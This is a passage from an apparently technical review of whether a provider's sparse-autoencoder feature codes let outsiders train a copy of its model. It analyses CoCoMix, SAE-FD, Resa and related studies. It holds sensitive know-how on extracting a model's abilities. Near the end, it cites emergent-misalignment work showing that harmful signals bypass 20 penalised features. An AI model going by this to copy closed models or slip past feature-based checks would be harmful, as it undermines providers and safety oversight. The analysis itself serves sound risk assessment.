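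Withholding them offers less protection than it seems to, because the missing gradient is on the student's side. Anyone with the encoder can compute all of the student's scores. For the features that are active in the teacher, the code already contains the teacher's scores. For the rest, the code reveals that each score was no higher than the smallest strength on the list, $\tau$. The outsider can therefore use

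$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{j \in A} (s_j - z_j)^2 + \sum_{j \notin A} \max(0,\ s_j - \tau)^2$$

In the example, $\tau$ is 2 and the student's scores for the inactive features are all at most 2, so only French text and legal language contribute to the loss, with errors of 1 and 9. Legal language now gets the largest gradient. How well this loss would train a real student is an open question, but it requires only the codes and the encoder.

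The naming loss doesn't have this problem, because softmax gives every feature a gradient. An outsider without the encoder can use it unchanged.

### Decoding the codes first

With the decoder, the outsider can train the student to match the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert M h_S - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

This is hidden-state distillation on a filtered target. In the example, the rebuilt activation is (3, 0, −2) and the original was (3, 0.2, −2). The student's error is 10.25 against the rebuilt version and 10.09 against the original, so the two targets would train it nearly the same way. The filtering can also be deliberate. An outsider who wants only the teacher's programming ability could decode just the features related to code.

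Comparing decoded activations penalizes a student less than comparing codes does when the student confuses near-duplicate features, which Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) describe as common in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose an SAE has two features for legal language whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the student activates the wrong one at the right strength of 1. Comparing the codes gives a squared error of 2, with 1 from the missing feature and 1 from the wrong one. Comparing the decoded activations gives 0.2.

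The drawback is that the target is dense again. The loss therefore needs a map between the two models, and it could fail as plain activation matching did for Khanbayov and Kurban.

### A dictionary of the student's own

Distilling sparse codes is an older idea than SAEs for language models. Tran, Gabbouj and Iosifidis (2021) applied it to image classifiers in *Knowledge Distillation By Sparse Representation Matching*. They learned a dictionary for one layer of the teacher and wrote the activation at each position in the image as a combination of a few directions from it. They considered training the student to reproduce the exact coefficients, but rejected this as too restrictive. Instead, they used two kinds of label to train the student, which learned its own dictionary with the same number of directions.

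At each position, the label is the index of the teacher's strongest direction, and the student's activation has to match the student's direction with that index more closely than any other. For the whole image, the label is the teacher's coefficients averaged over all positions, and the student's averages have to match them. The student then goes through ordinary distillation on the teacher's output probabilities.

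On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, the teacher reached 75.1% accuracy. A student with a third as many parameters reached 67.6% when trained alone, 73.3% with output distillation and 74.7% with the sparse stage added. The gains were larger when data was scarce. On a flower classification task with five training photos per class, another student reached 33.0% alone, 38.1% with output distillation and 51.2% with the sparse stage. A method that matched raw activations reached 39.2%.

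These results suggest that sparse codes can greatly reduce the data a student needs, but the setting is very different from a language model. The dictionaries had at most four times as many directions as the layer had channels, whereas the GPT-2 dictionary that Tack and colleagues used has 43 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

Tran and colleagues also tested each kind of label separately on CIFAR-100. Position labels alone gave 73.2% accuracy, no better than output distillation without them. Image averages alone gave 53.5%, well below the student with no teacher. This is some evidence that publishing one feature list per conversation, instead of one per token, would give little help to someone training a student model, though images and text may differ.

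An outsider would need only feature indices to use the position labels. These labels are close to the naming loss with one label per token, except that the student's dictionary replaces the prediction head. The student's feature numbers match the teacher's only because training on the labels makes them match. If the outsider trained an ordinary SAE on the student, its feature 6 would be unrelated to the teacher's feature 6. Martin-Linares and Ling note that learned features vary between training runs and sparsity levels. The outsider would first have to pair up the features, for instance by checking which ones fire on the same tokens.

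### Choosing the layer and the weight

An outsider can use codes only from the layers the provider picked, but can attach the loss anywhere in the student. The gradient from the feature loss reaches that layer and the ones before it. Later layers learn to use the result only through the next-token loss, so attaching the feature loss too near the end leaves few later layers to use it. Tack and colleagues took codes from the middle of GPT-2 and attached them a quarter of the way up their larger students. *Self-Regularized Flow Language Models* (2026) similarly pairs an early student layer with a deeper teacher layer, so that the student forms the teacher's later representations sooner. Swift and Psounis instead matched every student layer to one of several evenly spaced teacher layers.

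The right weight depends on whether the outsider sums the loss over features or averages it. With 32,768 features, an untrained student has a naming loss of about 10.4, close to its next-token loss if the vocabulary is of similar size. Tack and colleagues used a weight of 0.1. At that weight, squared error averaged over all features would have almost no effect, because a student that predicts zero for every feature already has an error of only about 0.001 when active strengths are around 1. Summing over the features makes the loss 32,768 times larger.

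*Compressing Streaming Neural Audio Encoders via Latent-Space Distillation* (2026) reports a related effect with raw activations, where summed squared error grows with the teacher's width. This caused no problems there because the training objective had only one term, so the learning rate could compensate for the larger scale. When the objective also includes a next-token loss, the weight $\lambda$ has to compensate for it.

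Because both losses change during training, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weight as they went, aiming to keep the feature loss at a fixed share $\rho$ of the total:

$$\lambda = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{feature}}}$$

If the weighted feature loss should make up 15% of the total loss, a next-token loss of 3 and a feature loss of 5 give a weight of 0.11. Anyone applying this rule to the naming loss would have to subtract its minimum first. With 32 labels, that minimum is 3.47, and including it would make the weight too small late in training.

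### Signs of failure

The most common warning sign is probably a feature loss that falls while the next-token loss stays the same as that of a student trained without codes. The prediction head or the map may be doing all the learning, or the student may already have had the features. To check, the outsider can freeze the student and train only the head. If the feature loss falls nearly as far, the student is learning very little from the codes. Another useful baseline is a head that ignores the text and learns only how often each feature fires, because common features alone can greatly reduce the naming loss.

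The next-token loss can also get worse. Han trained a working 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, with no next-token loss. Perplexity rose from 21 to more than a million in all three runs. The student's activations had changed, but its output matrix got no gradient and still fit the old ones. Output distillation alone lowered perplexity slightly, to 20.77, and adding the activation loss made it 0.16 higher than that.

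Swift and Psounis got a better result by combining activations with output distillation and the next-token loss. Their 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia student averaged 43.6% over nine benchmarks, compared with 42.3% when trained without the activations. Both experiments used raw activations, so they are only a rough guide to the results of training on sparse autoencoder codes.

A student can match its teacher's internal activity almost perfectly and still predict tokens poorly. In another of Han's tests, the student was a copy of the teacher with every layer except the input and output matrices reset to random values. Han trained it to match the teacher on a similarity score that ignores rotation and scale. The score reached 0.999 out of 1, yet the student almost never agreed with the teacher on the most likely next token. A student trained only on the teacher's output probabilities agreed 99%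 of the time, though its similarity score was only 0.89. Anyone measuring leakage should therefore judge the student by its next-token loss or benchmark scores, however well it predicts the codes.

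## Experiments that train a new student on another model's features

The closest published test of copying through features is CoCoMix (Continuous Concept Mixing), which Tack and colleagues developed at Meta in 2025. They trained new language models from scratch on the features of an existing one, then measured how well these models predicted text. The teacher was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The students had 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters, so two of the three were larger than their teacher. Someone copying a closed model would instead have a student weaker than its teacher.

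### How CoCoMix works

The teacher processes training text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. At each token, an existing SAE from Gao and colleagues takes the activation from the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers, scores 32,768 features, and keeps the top 32.

CoCoMix then picks four features per token as labels, using an attribution score:

$$a_j = s_j\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\big[-\log p_T(y_{t+1})\big]$$

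Here $s_j$ is the feature's score before the cut-off, $z_j$ is its strength in the code, and $y_{t+1}$ is the next token in the training text. To get the gradient, the method runs the rest of GPT-2 on the rebuilt activation and backpropagates the prediction loss.

Because the formula uses scores from before the cut-off, a feature that TopK switched off can still become a label. The labels also depend on the actual next token, regardless of what GPT-2 would have predicted. If the text "The best platform for buying tickets is the" continues with "website", a feature for website addresses could become a label even if GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "app". The student doesn't receive the labels as input, so it can't copy the answer from them. However, it trains partly on a rough description of the correct next token, so some of the benefit may come from the text instead of from anything GPT-2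 learned.

As printed, the formula gives the highest scores to active features that make the correct token less likely, because it uses the gradient of the loss without a minus sign. The paper describes the labels only as the most influential features. Anyone reproducing the method should check the sign in Meta's published code.

The student has a prediction head at its fourth layer (for the smallest student) or its sixth, and the naming loss trains this head to pick out the four labels. CoCoMix then feeds the head's predictions back into the student. It keeps the highest scores and multiplies them by a learned matrix $W$:

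$$\hat{c}_t = W\,\mathrm{TopK}(s_t) + b$$

In this formula, $s_t$ holds the student's own scores. The result is a vector with the same dimension as the student's residual stream. CoCoMix inserts it right after the token's own vector, so the later layers process a sequence twice as long, $(h_1, \hat{c}_1, h_2, \hat{c}_2, \dots)$. This is the mixing in the method's name. The later layers learn to use the extra vectors through the ordinary next-token loss.

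After training, the student predicts the features itself, so it runs without GPT-2 or the SAE.

### How much the students gained

The 21.5% saving comes from the 1.38-billion-parameter student, which was trained on 200 billion tokens and reached the final perplexity of ordinary training about 43 billion tokens early. Across the three sizes and eight tests, CoCoMix beat ordinary training in 23 of 24 comparisons. It did slightly worse in one comparison on Social IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. CoCoMix also lowered perplexity on held-out OpenWebText by 0.2 to 0.7, depending on the student's size.

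Those long runs compared CoCoMix only with ordinary training. For the comparison with logit distillation, Tack and colleagues trained each student on 20 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on held-out OpenWebText and the average over OpenWebText, LAMBADA and WikiText-103.

| Student | Test | Ordinary training | Logit distillation | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69M | Average of three | 61.8 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
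| 69M | OpenWebText | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.7 |
| 386M | Average of three | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| 386M | OpenWebText | 16.3 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
| 1.38B | Average of three | 18.6 | 18.5 | 18.1 |
| 1.38B | OpenWebText | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

The 69M student is the most relevant to copying, because it is the only student smaller than its teacher. Training on features lowered its average perplexity by only 0.3, or half a percent, compared with logit distillation. On OpenWebText alone, the reduction was 0.5, or 2%, about the same as for the largest student. So features helped the small student slightly, but training on GPT-2's output probabilities gave nearly all of the same improvement in average perplexity.

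About nine-tenths of the large lead at 386M comes from LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage. CoCoMix scored 19.3 there and logit distillation 24.6, while the two tied at 29.1 on WikiText-103. The paper gives no error ranges, so it's hard to know how much of a gap like this would appear in a second run.

CoCoMix's benchmark gains are also small, and at 1.38B they depend partly on one test. The smallest student averaged 42.7% over five multiple-choice tests after ordinary training, 42.8% with logit distillation and 42.9% with CoCoMix. At 1.38B the averages were 48.7%, 49.1% and 49.7%. On one of the five tests, WinoGrande, which has two options per question, the ordinary 1.38B model scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, and CoCoMix scored 53.0%. Without WinoGrande, CoCoMix's average gain over ordinary training at this size falls from 1.0 points to 0.5.

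CoCoMix did better than logit distillation when the training text was unlike the text the teacher was trained on. On OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, the student trained with logit distillation fell behind an ordinarily trained student partway through the run, while the CoCoMix student stayed ahead. Tack and colleagues think this happens because the teacher's full set of probabilities is a poor training target for a student that has surpassed the teacher, whereas a CoCoMix student can ignore unhelpful features.

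As evidence, the paper cites the mixing matrix of the 386M student, where about 1,900 features (5.8%) had weights close to zero. But training also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that do nothing, so these could be features that the student almost never predicted.

A handful of chosen examples suggest that feature numbers have the same meaning in the student as in GPT-2, with some errors. When Tack and colleagues amplified the feature for website addresses in a student, the student completed the ticket prompt with "Ticketmaster.com". Amplifying the same feature number in GPT-2 also produced a web address. With a different prompt, amplifying a feature for phones made GPT-2 write about Android devices but made the student write about a database.

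### Fewer tokens, but more computation per token

Tack and colleagues gave the comparison models wider layers to match the parameter counts, but they didn't match the computation, which the inserted vectors increase. They estimate that training the smallest student on 20 billion tokens takes 3.37 × 10¹⁸ operations, 17% more than the 2.88 × 10¹⁸ for ordinary training.

The extra cost is much higher for the larger students, because they insert the vectors earlier. In the 1.38B student the vectors enter at layer 6 of 24, so 18 of the 24 layers handle twice as many positions:

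$$\frac{6 + 2 \times 18}{24} = 1.75$$

The output matrix still runs only once per token, and the comparison model is slightly wider, which together bring the ratio down to about 1.65. (The same count for the smallest student gives 1.17, matching the published figure.) The 1.38B student needed 78.5% as many tokens as ordinary training, and

$$0.785 \times 1.65 \approx 1.30$$

So it used roughly 30% more computation to reach the same perplexity. Measured in compute instead of data, its leakage is about −0.3.

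The smallest student did save computation. Tack and colleagues report that it needed 141 billion tokens to match the perplexity that ordinary training reached after 200 billion. Each token took 17% more computation, so the student used about 18% less overall. CoCoMix could therefore help an outsider who is short of training text, but whether it also saves computation depends on the size of the student and how early the vectors enter it.

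Extra positions can also help a model regardless of what they contain, because they let it do more computation. To test this, Tack and colleagues inserted learned blank vectors, known as pause tokens, at the same layer. With the smallest student, they report a perplexity of 25.3 for ordinary training, 25.1 for pause tokens and 24.7 for CoCoMix. By that measure, about a third of CoCoMix's gain came from the extra positions and the rest from the features.

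The parameter counts have a smaller imbalance. The smallest student's mixing matrix has 16.8 million weights, but its parameter count includes only the 32 columns used for any one token. The student therefore stores almost a quarter more weights than the model it is compared with. For the 1.38B student, the difference is about 5%.

The version that Tack and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 has the same results and main table as the first release. Its abstract no longer lists pause tokens among the methods that CoCoMix beats, but the paper still includes the comparison.

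### Which parts of the method matter

Tack and colleagues also tested CoCoMix with parts removed or replaced, training the smallest student on 20 billion tokens. These tests are more informative for a provider than the main result, because an outsider might have access to only some parts of the method.

**Choosing labels by attribution.** When the labels were simply the strongest features, the student learned more slowly. With attribution it reached the same perplexity using 17.5% fewer tokens. This matters because indices and strengths are enough to find the strongest features, but attribution needs gradients through the teacher. If the same ratio held for the 1.38B student, then training on the strongest features would take

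$$\frac{0.785}{0.825} \approx 0.95$$

times as many tokens as ordinary training. The saving would shrink from 21.5% to about 5%. This is a rough estimate, since it combines runs of different sizes and lengths. But it suggests that attribution scores could be the most sensitive thing on a provider's list of possible releases, even though they look like a harmless extra for auditors.

To use CoCoMix, an outsider would also need attribution scores for the next token in a text that they supply. An interface built for auditors would probably explain the token that the model chose to write, and a provider could offer that without offering the scores CoCoMix needs. It is unknown how well a student would learn from scores for the model's own choice.

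In the version without mixing, the student has the prediction head and the naming loss but no inserted vectors. This is the simplest way to train on codes and the cleanest test of them, because it adds no computation to the student's later layers and the head can be discarded after training. It improved perplexity modestly, but the full gain required inserting vectors as well. Inserting vectors without training the head on features had little effect, even though it raised the parameter count from 53 to 69 million.

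Tack and colleagues also tried adding the vector to the token's own vector rather than inserting it separately, which avoids doubling the sequence length. This method still beat ordinary training, though by less than insertion did. An outsider with limited computing power would probably choose it.

CoCoMix also tested predicting GPT-2's raw activations instead of its features. A small two-layer network was trained to predict GPT-2's whole activation from the student's, and CoCoMix inserted a compressed version of that prediction. Measuring the error by absolute difference, squared difference or cosine distance gave worse students than predicting features did in all three cases. The plot has no curve for ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether predicting raw activations was worse than having no teacher at all.

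Their explanation is that the SAE separates out meaningful features, while a raw activation also contains noise. This is plausible and fits the failures of plain activation matching that Khanbayov and Kurban found. But the test changed two things at once, because the features had gone through attribution, which used the correct next token, and the raw activations had not. A fairer test would compare raw activations with the four strongest features chosen without attribution. Zhang and colleagues also compared features with raw activations, but in a model trained to learn new tasks while keeping its old behaviour, so the teacher and student were the same network at different times.

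### What CoCoMix leaves open about copying

CoCoMix doesn't include a comparison with a student trained on text that the teacher wrote, which is the baseline that matters most to a provider. Tack and colleagues left it out because it would have required generating more than 20 billion tokens. They also didn't train a student on output probabilities and features together, which would show whether the features add anything for an outsider who already has the probabilities.

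The logit distillation may also have been weaker than it could be, since it had a weight of only 0.1 next to the ordinary loss. The paper says this value consistently worked well but doesn't show results for other values. A low weight makes sense when the teacher is weaker than the student, but an outsider with a far stronger teacher would probably want to rely on it more.

The biggest limitation is the size of the teacher. GPT-2 has less than twice as many parameters as the smallest student, and both trained on the same kind of text, so GPT-2 could do little that the student couldn't learn alone. The gap between a frontier model and an outsider's model could be much larger. The teacher's features might then contain more that is worth learning, or they might describe distinctions that a weak student can't make.

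Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a version with a newer teacher. The nearest follow-up, *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), doesn't use a teacher. Its model, ConceptLM, compresses its own hidden states into a vocabulary of concepts, learns to predict the next concept, and uses that prediction to help choose the next token.

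ConceptLM improves by predicting concepts that it made up itself, so some of CoCoMix's gain may come from having a second prediction target, and would appear with almost any sensible set of labels. Taking the labels from a GPT-2 with random weights, which has features but no knowledge, would test this. If the student still improved, that part of the gain would not come from copying another model's knowledge.

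### Classifiers that use features as inputs

Some methods use the terms "teacher", "student" and "SAE" but don't test copying. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds small classifiers whose decisions people can check. It starts with a large frozen model, the backbone, and an SAE trained on it. The teacher is an ordinary classifier that takes the backbone's activations as input, and the student is a simpler classifier that takes a small selection of SAE features.

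The method chooses these features one at a time. In each round, it finds the inputs where the student's answers are furthest from the teacher's and looks for tokens or image patches that mattered for the teacher's answer but not for the student's. It then adds the feature active there that best explains the remaining disagreement. Across six image and two text datasets, the students stayed close to the teacher's accuracy and used far fewer features than earlier methods of this kind.

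After training, a CoCoMix student predicts the features itself, whereas the student in *AnyBottle* still needs the backbone and the SAE to compute them for each image or text it classifies. An outsider's classifier would therefore stop working if the provider closed the interface, because the backbone and the SAE run only on the provider's machines.

The experiment by Stammer and colleagues shows how little an outsider needs for a narrow task. They keep only each feature's highest strength anywhere in the input, so one short list per text is enough. A provider might offer auditors the same kind of summary. A similar summary was a poor target for training a student in the image experiments by Tran and colleagues, but this kind of summary works well as input to a classifier. Outsiders could therefore build spam or content filters on a provider's features. They would be using the model in a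 way the provider may not have priced or permitted, but they wouldn't have copied the model.

### Features that anyone could predict from the words

A student can also learn to predict features very accurately and gain almost nothing, as a model named seq2feature shows. Its developer took an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and trained a small network to predict 2,048 of the SAE's features from text alone. The network takes up 5.3 MB, while Gemma and the SAE need about 18 GB, over 3,000 times as much.

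For each short span of text, seq2feature predicts the five most likely features. The test counts how many of them fired in Gemma somewhere in that span.

| Method | Share of its top five that fired |
|---|---|
| Five random features | 7% |
| The five most common features, every time | 30% |
| A model that sees which words occur but not their order | 84% |
| seq2feature | 96% |

The 84% is the most informative figure. A model that ignores word order still achieves most of the performance, so many of these features must depend mainly on which words are present. One of them, for example, fires on words such as "cold", "frozen" and "ice", and could be predicted with a word list.

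Training seq2feature took about 4,200 documents. It can detect that a piece of text imports a Python module, because Gemma has a feature for that, but it can't write Python because it has no way to produce text. It learned Gemma's labels for things that are already visible in the text. A student language model that learned the same labels would gain very little, since it also gets the text as input.

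The test is also easy, because about 138 features fire in a typical span and naming any five of them earns a perfect score. While seq2feature reliably finds the obvious features, it is much less accurate across all the features and their strengths, where its predictions have a cosine similarity of only 0.54 with Gemma's real features.

The naming loss can hide this difference. For example, a dictionary might have 32,768 features with 32 active on each token, of which 28 depend only on nearby words and four require understanding the text. The loss starts at about 10.40 and can't go below 3.47. A student that learns the 28 easy features perfectly, and nothing about the other four, reaches 4.59. It gets 84% of the possible improvement without learning any of the features that reflect the teacher's ability.

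Copying could happen through the four hard features. Suppose a feature fires on the line that will make a program crash. No word list could predict this, so a student would have to follow what the program does, and it would get feedback on every line about whether it had succeeded. Ordinary text rarely contains feedback that precise. The average accuracy of a feature predictor is therefore a poor measure of risk, because a dictionary could consist almost entirely of word-level features and still contain a few hundred from which a student could learn something valuable.

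It may also explain why attribution helped so much in CoCoMix. The strongest features on a token might often describe the token itself, which the student has just read, while attribution favours features that affect what comes next. Tack and colleagues didn't test this, but they could have trained a word-level predictor on both sets of labels and checked which set it predicted more accurately.

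## Experiments where student and teacher share an architecture

A student that starts as a copy of its teacher can pass its activations straight through the teacher's SAE, so it doesn't need the prediction head that CoCoMix students needed for learning GPT-2's features. Researchers have used this to stop models forgetting old tasks, to improve reasoning cheaply and to keep fine-tuning from making a model unsafe. Most of the language models in these experiments have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are far more capable than GPT-2, but only Resa tried to move an ability from one model to another.

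### Holding a model to its own earlier features

When a model learns one task after another, it usually gets worse at the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. SAE-FD, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, counters this by penalising changes in the model's features. It has three stages:

1. Before the first task, an SAE learns to rebuild the output of the feed-forward block in the model's last layer. Its dictionary has eight features for each entry of the activation.
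2. The model learns a task through LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. It then processes 200 of the task's training examples again, and the method saves its activation at every token.
3. During later tasks, each training step also runs a few saved examples through the current model. The frozen SAE encodes the old and new activations, and the loss penalises the difference.

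The penalty has two parts. A cosine loss compares the direction of the whole feature vector, and a squared error compares the strengths of the features that were active in the saved version. Features that were inactive can change in strength so that new tasks can use them.

Zhang and colleagues tested SAE-FD on three 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA-2-Chat, Vicuna and Mistral. They trained each model on the eight tasks of TRACE, a benchmark that ranges from judging opinions in Chinese to completing Python code. They measured average accuracy after the last task and the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the model learned them. With ordinary fine-tuning, Vicuna's final average accuracy was 40.2%, and its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 15.4 points. With SAE-FD, its final accuracy was about 53% and the average drop was 0.7 points, but training took 1.85 times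 as long.

The most relevant comparison for copying replaces the feature loss with squared error on the raw activations.

| Model | Training target | Average accuracy | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Raw activations | 51.31% | −0.96 |
| Vicuna | SAE features | 53.50% | −0.69 |
| Mistral | Raw activations | 56.80% | −3.33 |
| Mistral | SAE features | 57.13% | −1.47 |

Features did better than raw activations on both models, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. For Mistral, the main results list SAE-FD with 57.80% accuracy and a forgetting score of −1.63, while this table lists 57.13% and −1.47, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If these are two runs of the same method, accuracy differed by 0.67 points between runs, twice the gap between features and raw activations. The gap in forgetting is too large for such variation to explain.

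The 1.86-point gap between features and raw activations on Mistral could come from the loss weight. SAE-FD adjusts this weight during training, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they did the same for raw activations. On LLaMA-2, fixing the weight increased forgetting by 1.92 points, so a fixed weight in the raw-activation runs could explain the whole gap. Those runs also used plain squared error, with no cosine term, so they differed in the loss function as well as the target.

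The larger accuracy gap on Vicuna, 2.19 points, could be partly due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues varied the feature loss's share of the total loss, LLaMA-2's accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 54.35%. They don't report how much results on TRACE vary across random seeds, but Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) reran SAE-FD with three seeds per model in *From Weights to Features*. The standard deviation of its score was 2.5 points on Gemma 2 9B and 0.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

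The rerun confirms that SAE-FD reduces forgetting. It raised the final score on TRACE from 37.9 to 56.5 for Gemma and from 55.6 to 59.7 for Llama. But Ning and colleagues didn't include a version that matched raw activations, so nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between that approach and SAE-FD.

A test on image models suggests that using SAE features rather than other directions may matter less than Zhang and colleagues think. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, penalised changes in a model's activations along a few chosen directions. On a set of bird photos, directions from an SAE gave 72.6% accuracy, the directions of greatest variance gave 71.6%, and random directions gave 70.7%. On artistic renderings of objects, all three were within 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, directions from the model's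 own classifier did best, at 77.3% against 76.1% for the SAE. The main experiments didn't test large dictionaries, since their SAEs had fewer features than the activation has entries.

Zhang and colleagues argue that SAE features separate concepts that overlap in raw activations, so the loss can protect old knowledge without blocking new learning. But their SAE may not separate concepts well, because they trained it on only one activation per text, with up to 2,000 texts from each source. The eight sources they name would supply at most 16,000 activations, fewer than half the number of features in the dictionary (32,768).

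### Why SAE-FD says little about copying

In SAE-FD, the teacher is an earlier version of the student, so the student starts with all of the teacher's abilities and the loss only has to keep it from drifting away. Learning from a closed model is much harder because the student has to develop an ability it doesn't start with.

The method also uses more information than a provider would expose by publishing codes. It saves raw activations, about 0.8 GB per task, and re-encodes them when needed. Its cosine loss uses the dense scores from before the cut-off, which a sparse code doesn't contain.

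In one ablation, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 with only the squared error on active features, a loss that an outsider could compute from just the codes and the encoder. Accuracy was 52.57%, almost the same as the 52.70% with both parts of the loss, though forgetting rose from 0.46 to 0.84 points. So codes and an encoder are enough to keep a model close to where it already is. No one has tested whether they can pull a different model towards the teacher.

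### Resa: an SAE as the teacher

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, tried to transfer an ability between models. Their target was R1-Distill, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had already trained to reason in writing. The sources were copies of R1-Distill given further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

They began by training an SAE on the source's activations at layer 12 of 28, using maths questions with checked answers but no working. Then they froze the SAE and inserted it at the same layer of the target, so that the later layers ran on the rebuilt activation. LoRA matrices throughout the target learned to minimise

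$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde{p}\,\|\,p)$$

where $p$ is the target's next-token distribution without the SAE and $\tilde{p}$ is its distribution with the SAE inserted. This is the same measure of difference as in logit distillation, but here both distributions come from the target. After training, they removed the SAE.

The rationale for this loss is that the SAE reconstructs the source's activations well, so the target's activations must become more like the source's for the SAE to do little damage inside the target. But the loss contains no reward for a correct answer and no output from the source, which can affect the target only through the SAE's weights. The training signal comes entirely from reconstruction error, so if the SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly, the loss would be zero from the start and the target would learn nothing.

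The reported gains are large. R1-Distill averaged 41.18% over six maths and science tests, and a source model trained with reinforcement learning on a question set called STILL averaged 48.16%. Training R1-Distill with that source's SAE raised its average to 47.28%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers gave 39.00%, slightly worse than no training. Wang and colleagues put the cost at about one dollar and 20 minutes on two GPUs. Their main claim is that the method keeps over 97% of the performance of reinforcement learning at less than a two-thousandth of the cost.

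### Eliciting an ability or importing it

Training can improve a student by eliciting an ability that its weights already support but that it rarely uses, or by importing an ability that it lacked. Importing is a much greater threat to the provider, because an outsider may be able to elicit an existing ability without the provider's model.

Removing the teacher from Resa makes it possible to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues removed it by training the SAE on R1-Distill itself and then using that SAE to train R1-Distill. The paper's main claim is about this version. On a second question set, DeepScaleR, it scored 47.41%, which is 97% of the 48.74% reached by a model with full reinforcement learning.

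The source model also varied in how many steps of reinforcement learning on STILL it had received. At zero steps, it was R1-Distill itself. Some SAEs started from an existing SAE for R1-Distill, and the others from random weights.

| Reinforcement learning steps in the source | Existing SAE, trained further | SAE trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 44.73% | 48.06% |
| 1 | 47.98% | 47.69% |
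| 10 | 44.43% | 45.26% |
| 50 | 46.93% | 49.31% |
| 100 | 49.46% | 48.88% |
| 500 | 48.43% | 45.77% |
| 2,000 | 47.28% | 47.36% |
| 3,000 | 45.11% | 47.20% |

Training the source for longer did not steadily improve the results. With an SAE trained from scratch, R1-Distill did slightly better as its own source than with the source trained for 2,000 steps, even though that source had the highest scores itself. With the existing SAE, R1-Distill did 2.55 points worse as its own source. But the first column also jumps by 3.25 points between zero steps and one, and a single step of reinforcement learning can hardly have given the source a new ability. Differences of this size are probably noise. Three of the six tests have only 30 or 40 questions, so a few lucky answers can noticeably move the average.

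Three pairs of runs, two on STILL and one on DeepScaleR, differ only in whether the SAE came from R1-Distill or from the best source model trained with reinforcement learning. Across these pairs, the average gain over untrained R1-Distill was 5.6 points with its own SAE and 6.6 points with the other model's. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore appeared without a separate teacher, and the remaining point is too small to distinguish from noise.

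Another of their results fits this reading. Wang and colleagues applied the method to two related models without R1-Distill's reasoning training, then attached the resulting LoRA matrices to R1-Distill. It scored 47.86% and 47.54%, as high as when the matrices came from R1-Distill itself. They interpret this as evidence of a portable reasoning ability. A simpler explanation is that R1-Distill already had the ability, and that many different small changes to its weights can bring it out. They agree that the necessary features were already in R1-Distill.

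A useful control would replace the SAE with random noise of the same size as its reconstruction error. If the target still improved, the features would have contributed nothing. Resa was also a weak test of importing abilities, because its sources were versions of the target trained with some reinforcement learning, which may mostly elicit abilities the target already had. The results don't rule out importing abilities from a much stronger teacher.

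CoCoMix doesn't have this problem because its students started from random weights and had no existing capabilities to elicit. An outsider would more likely start from a capable open model, so any test of leakage on such a model should include a version where the features come from the student's own SAE.

### Using features to constrain fine-tuning

Other researchers have used SAE features to limit what a model learns. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving wrong financial advice, starts to behave badly in general. They wanted Llama 3.1 8B to learn the narrow behaviour without the general one.

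They first compared the original model with a misaligned copy to find features whose strength had changed. They then tested candidates by steering, keeping features that could make the original model misbehave and make the misaligned copy behave better. This left 20 features. During fine-tuning, a penalty applied only when one of them moved past its value in the original model in the harmful direction:

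$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \sum_{j \in K^+} \max(0,\ z_j - z_j^{\text{orig}})^2 + \sum_{j \in K^-} \max(0,\ z_j^{\text{orig}} - z_j)^2$$

Here $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. The penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Penalising random features didn't work.

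So a very short list of features can strongly affect training if someone chooses them by testing what each one does. But the misalignment came back with more epochs of training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the retrained model's activation at the penalised layer with the original model's, the misbehaviour disappeared, so the harmful signal was passing through that layer, apparently along directions that the 20 features didn't cover. A student trained to copy features could similarly match the listed features while computing its answers another way.

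Several related methods put features to different uses:

- Ning and colleagues let each feature drift within a budget and penalise only the excess, which matched or beat SAE-FD at about a third of its cost per step.
- Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, hold safety-related features at their original values on harmful prompts while also restricting weight updates, which cut the share of harmful answers from LLaMA-2 after fine-tuning from 52% to 11%.
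- *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses the decoder instead of the codes, building the starting values of LoRA matrices from the directions of safety features.

### What a shared architecture provides

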